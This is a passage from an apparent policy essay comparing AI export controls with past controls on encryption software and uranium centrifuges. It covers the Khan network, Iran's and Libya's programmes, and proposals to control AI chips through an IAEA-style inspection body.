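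A similar mistake is possible with AI. If the US allowed foreigners to use only a version of a model that was worse at finding flaws, foreign maintainers would find fewer flaws in software that Americans also use. The flaws they missed could remain after the policy ended.

The comparison is poor in other ways. Encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a flaw-finding model can also help its user attack others, so the case for restriction is stronger for AI. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from published descriptions, but nobody can train a leading AI model that way. The count of 35 countries would also be far lower for leading AI models, most of which come from the US and China. An agreement between those two countries could cover most of the supply, which would have been impossible for encryption. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, though, they spread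 as easily as encryption software did.

### Uranium centrifuges

Centrifuges are a harder case for people who think controls are useless. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter atoms needed for a bomb begin to separate from the rest. One machine separates very little, so a country that wants a bomb needs thousands connected together. Since the 1970s, supplier countries have restricted exports of the machines, their parts and the special metals used to make them.

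In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. He found that many states had built centrifuges largely on their own, often with small teams and fairly simple equipment. He concluded that even developing countries could now do so, and that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on whether states want them than on controlling the technology.

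Supporters of controls reply that the restrictions still delayed states by years. Iran began its centrifuge programme in 1985 and in 1987 bought designs and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from a European company in the 1970s. Even with this help, Iran did not start enriching uranium on a large scale until 2007. Libya bought from the same network but gave up its programme in December 2003, soon after Western authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts.

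Export controls explain only part of Iran's 22 years. War, poor management and negotiated suspensions also slowed the work. But a long delay gives governments time for inspections, sanctions and negotiations, and the other country time to change its mind. A five-month delay leaves little time for any of this.

Nuclear weapons also show that states don't always build what they can. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, although many more countries have the technical ability. Most states that could have built the bomb decided not to, partly because of treaties and alliances. Kemp's findings therefore undermine both the case for relying on export controls and the argument that someone else will always supply a capability.

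Governments have less reason to hold back from AI than from nuclear weapons. A country can give up nuclear weapons and lose little economically, but almost every government wants capable AI for its hospitals, companies and armed forces. The same model may write both cyberattacks and business software, so a country can't easily give up only the dangerous part.

A country has to build each centrifuge separately, but it can copy a published AI model in hours. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI is becoming less like uranium and more like malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that a commercial model is a service that hundreds of millions of people depend on, so cutting off access has consequences that locking up uranium doesn't. A centrifuge built to a 1970s design can still produce material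 for a bomb, but an old AI model becomes less useful to an attacker as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

The comparison works much better for the chips that train AI models. Like centrifuges, they are precise machines that few companies can make, and a developer needs thousands of them in one place or linked together. Gomes proposes an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Chips that allow their use to be verified would support its work. Its inspectors would find it harder to judge what they saw, because the same chips can train a model for attacking networks or one for reading medical scans. Chips already in use also lack this feature, so the system would take years to cover most of the world's computing power.
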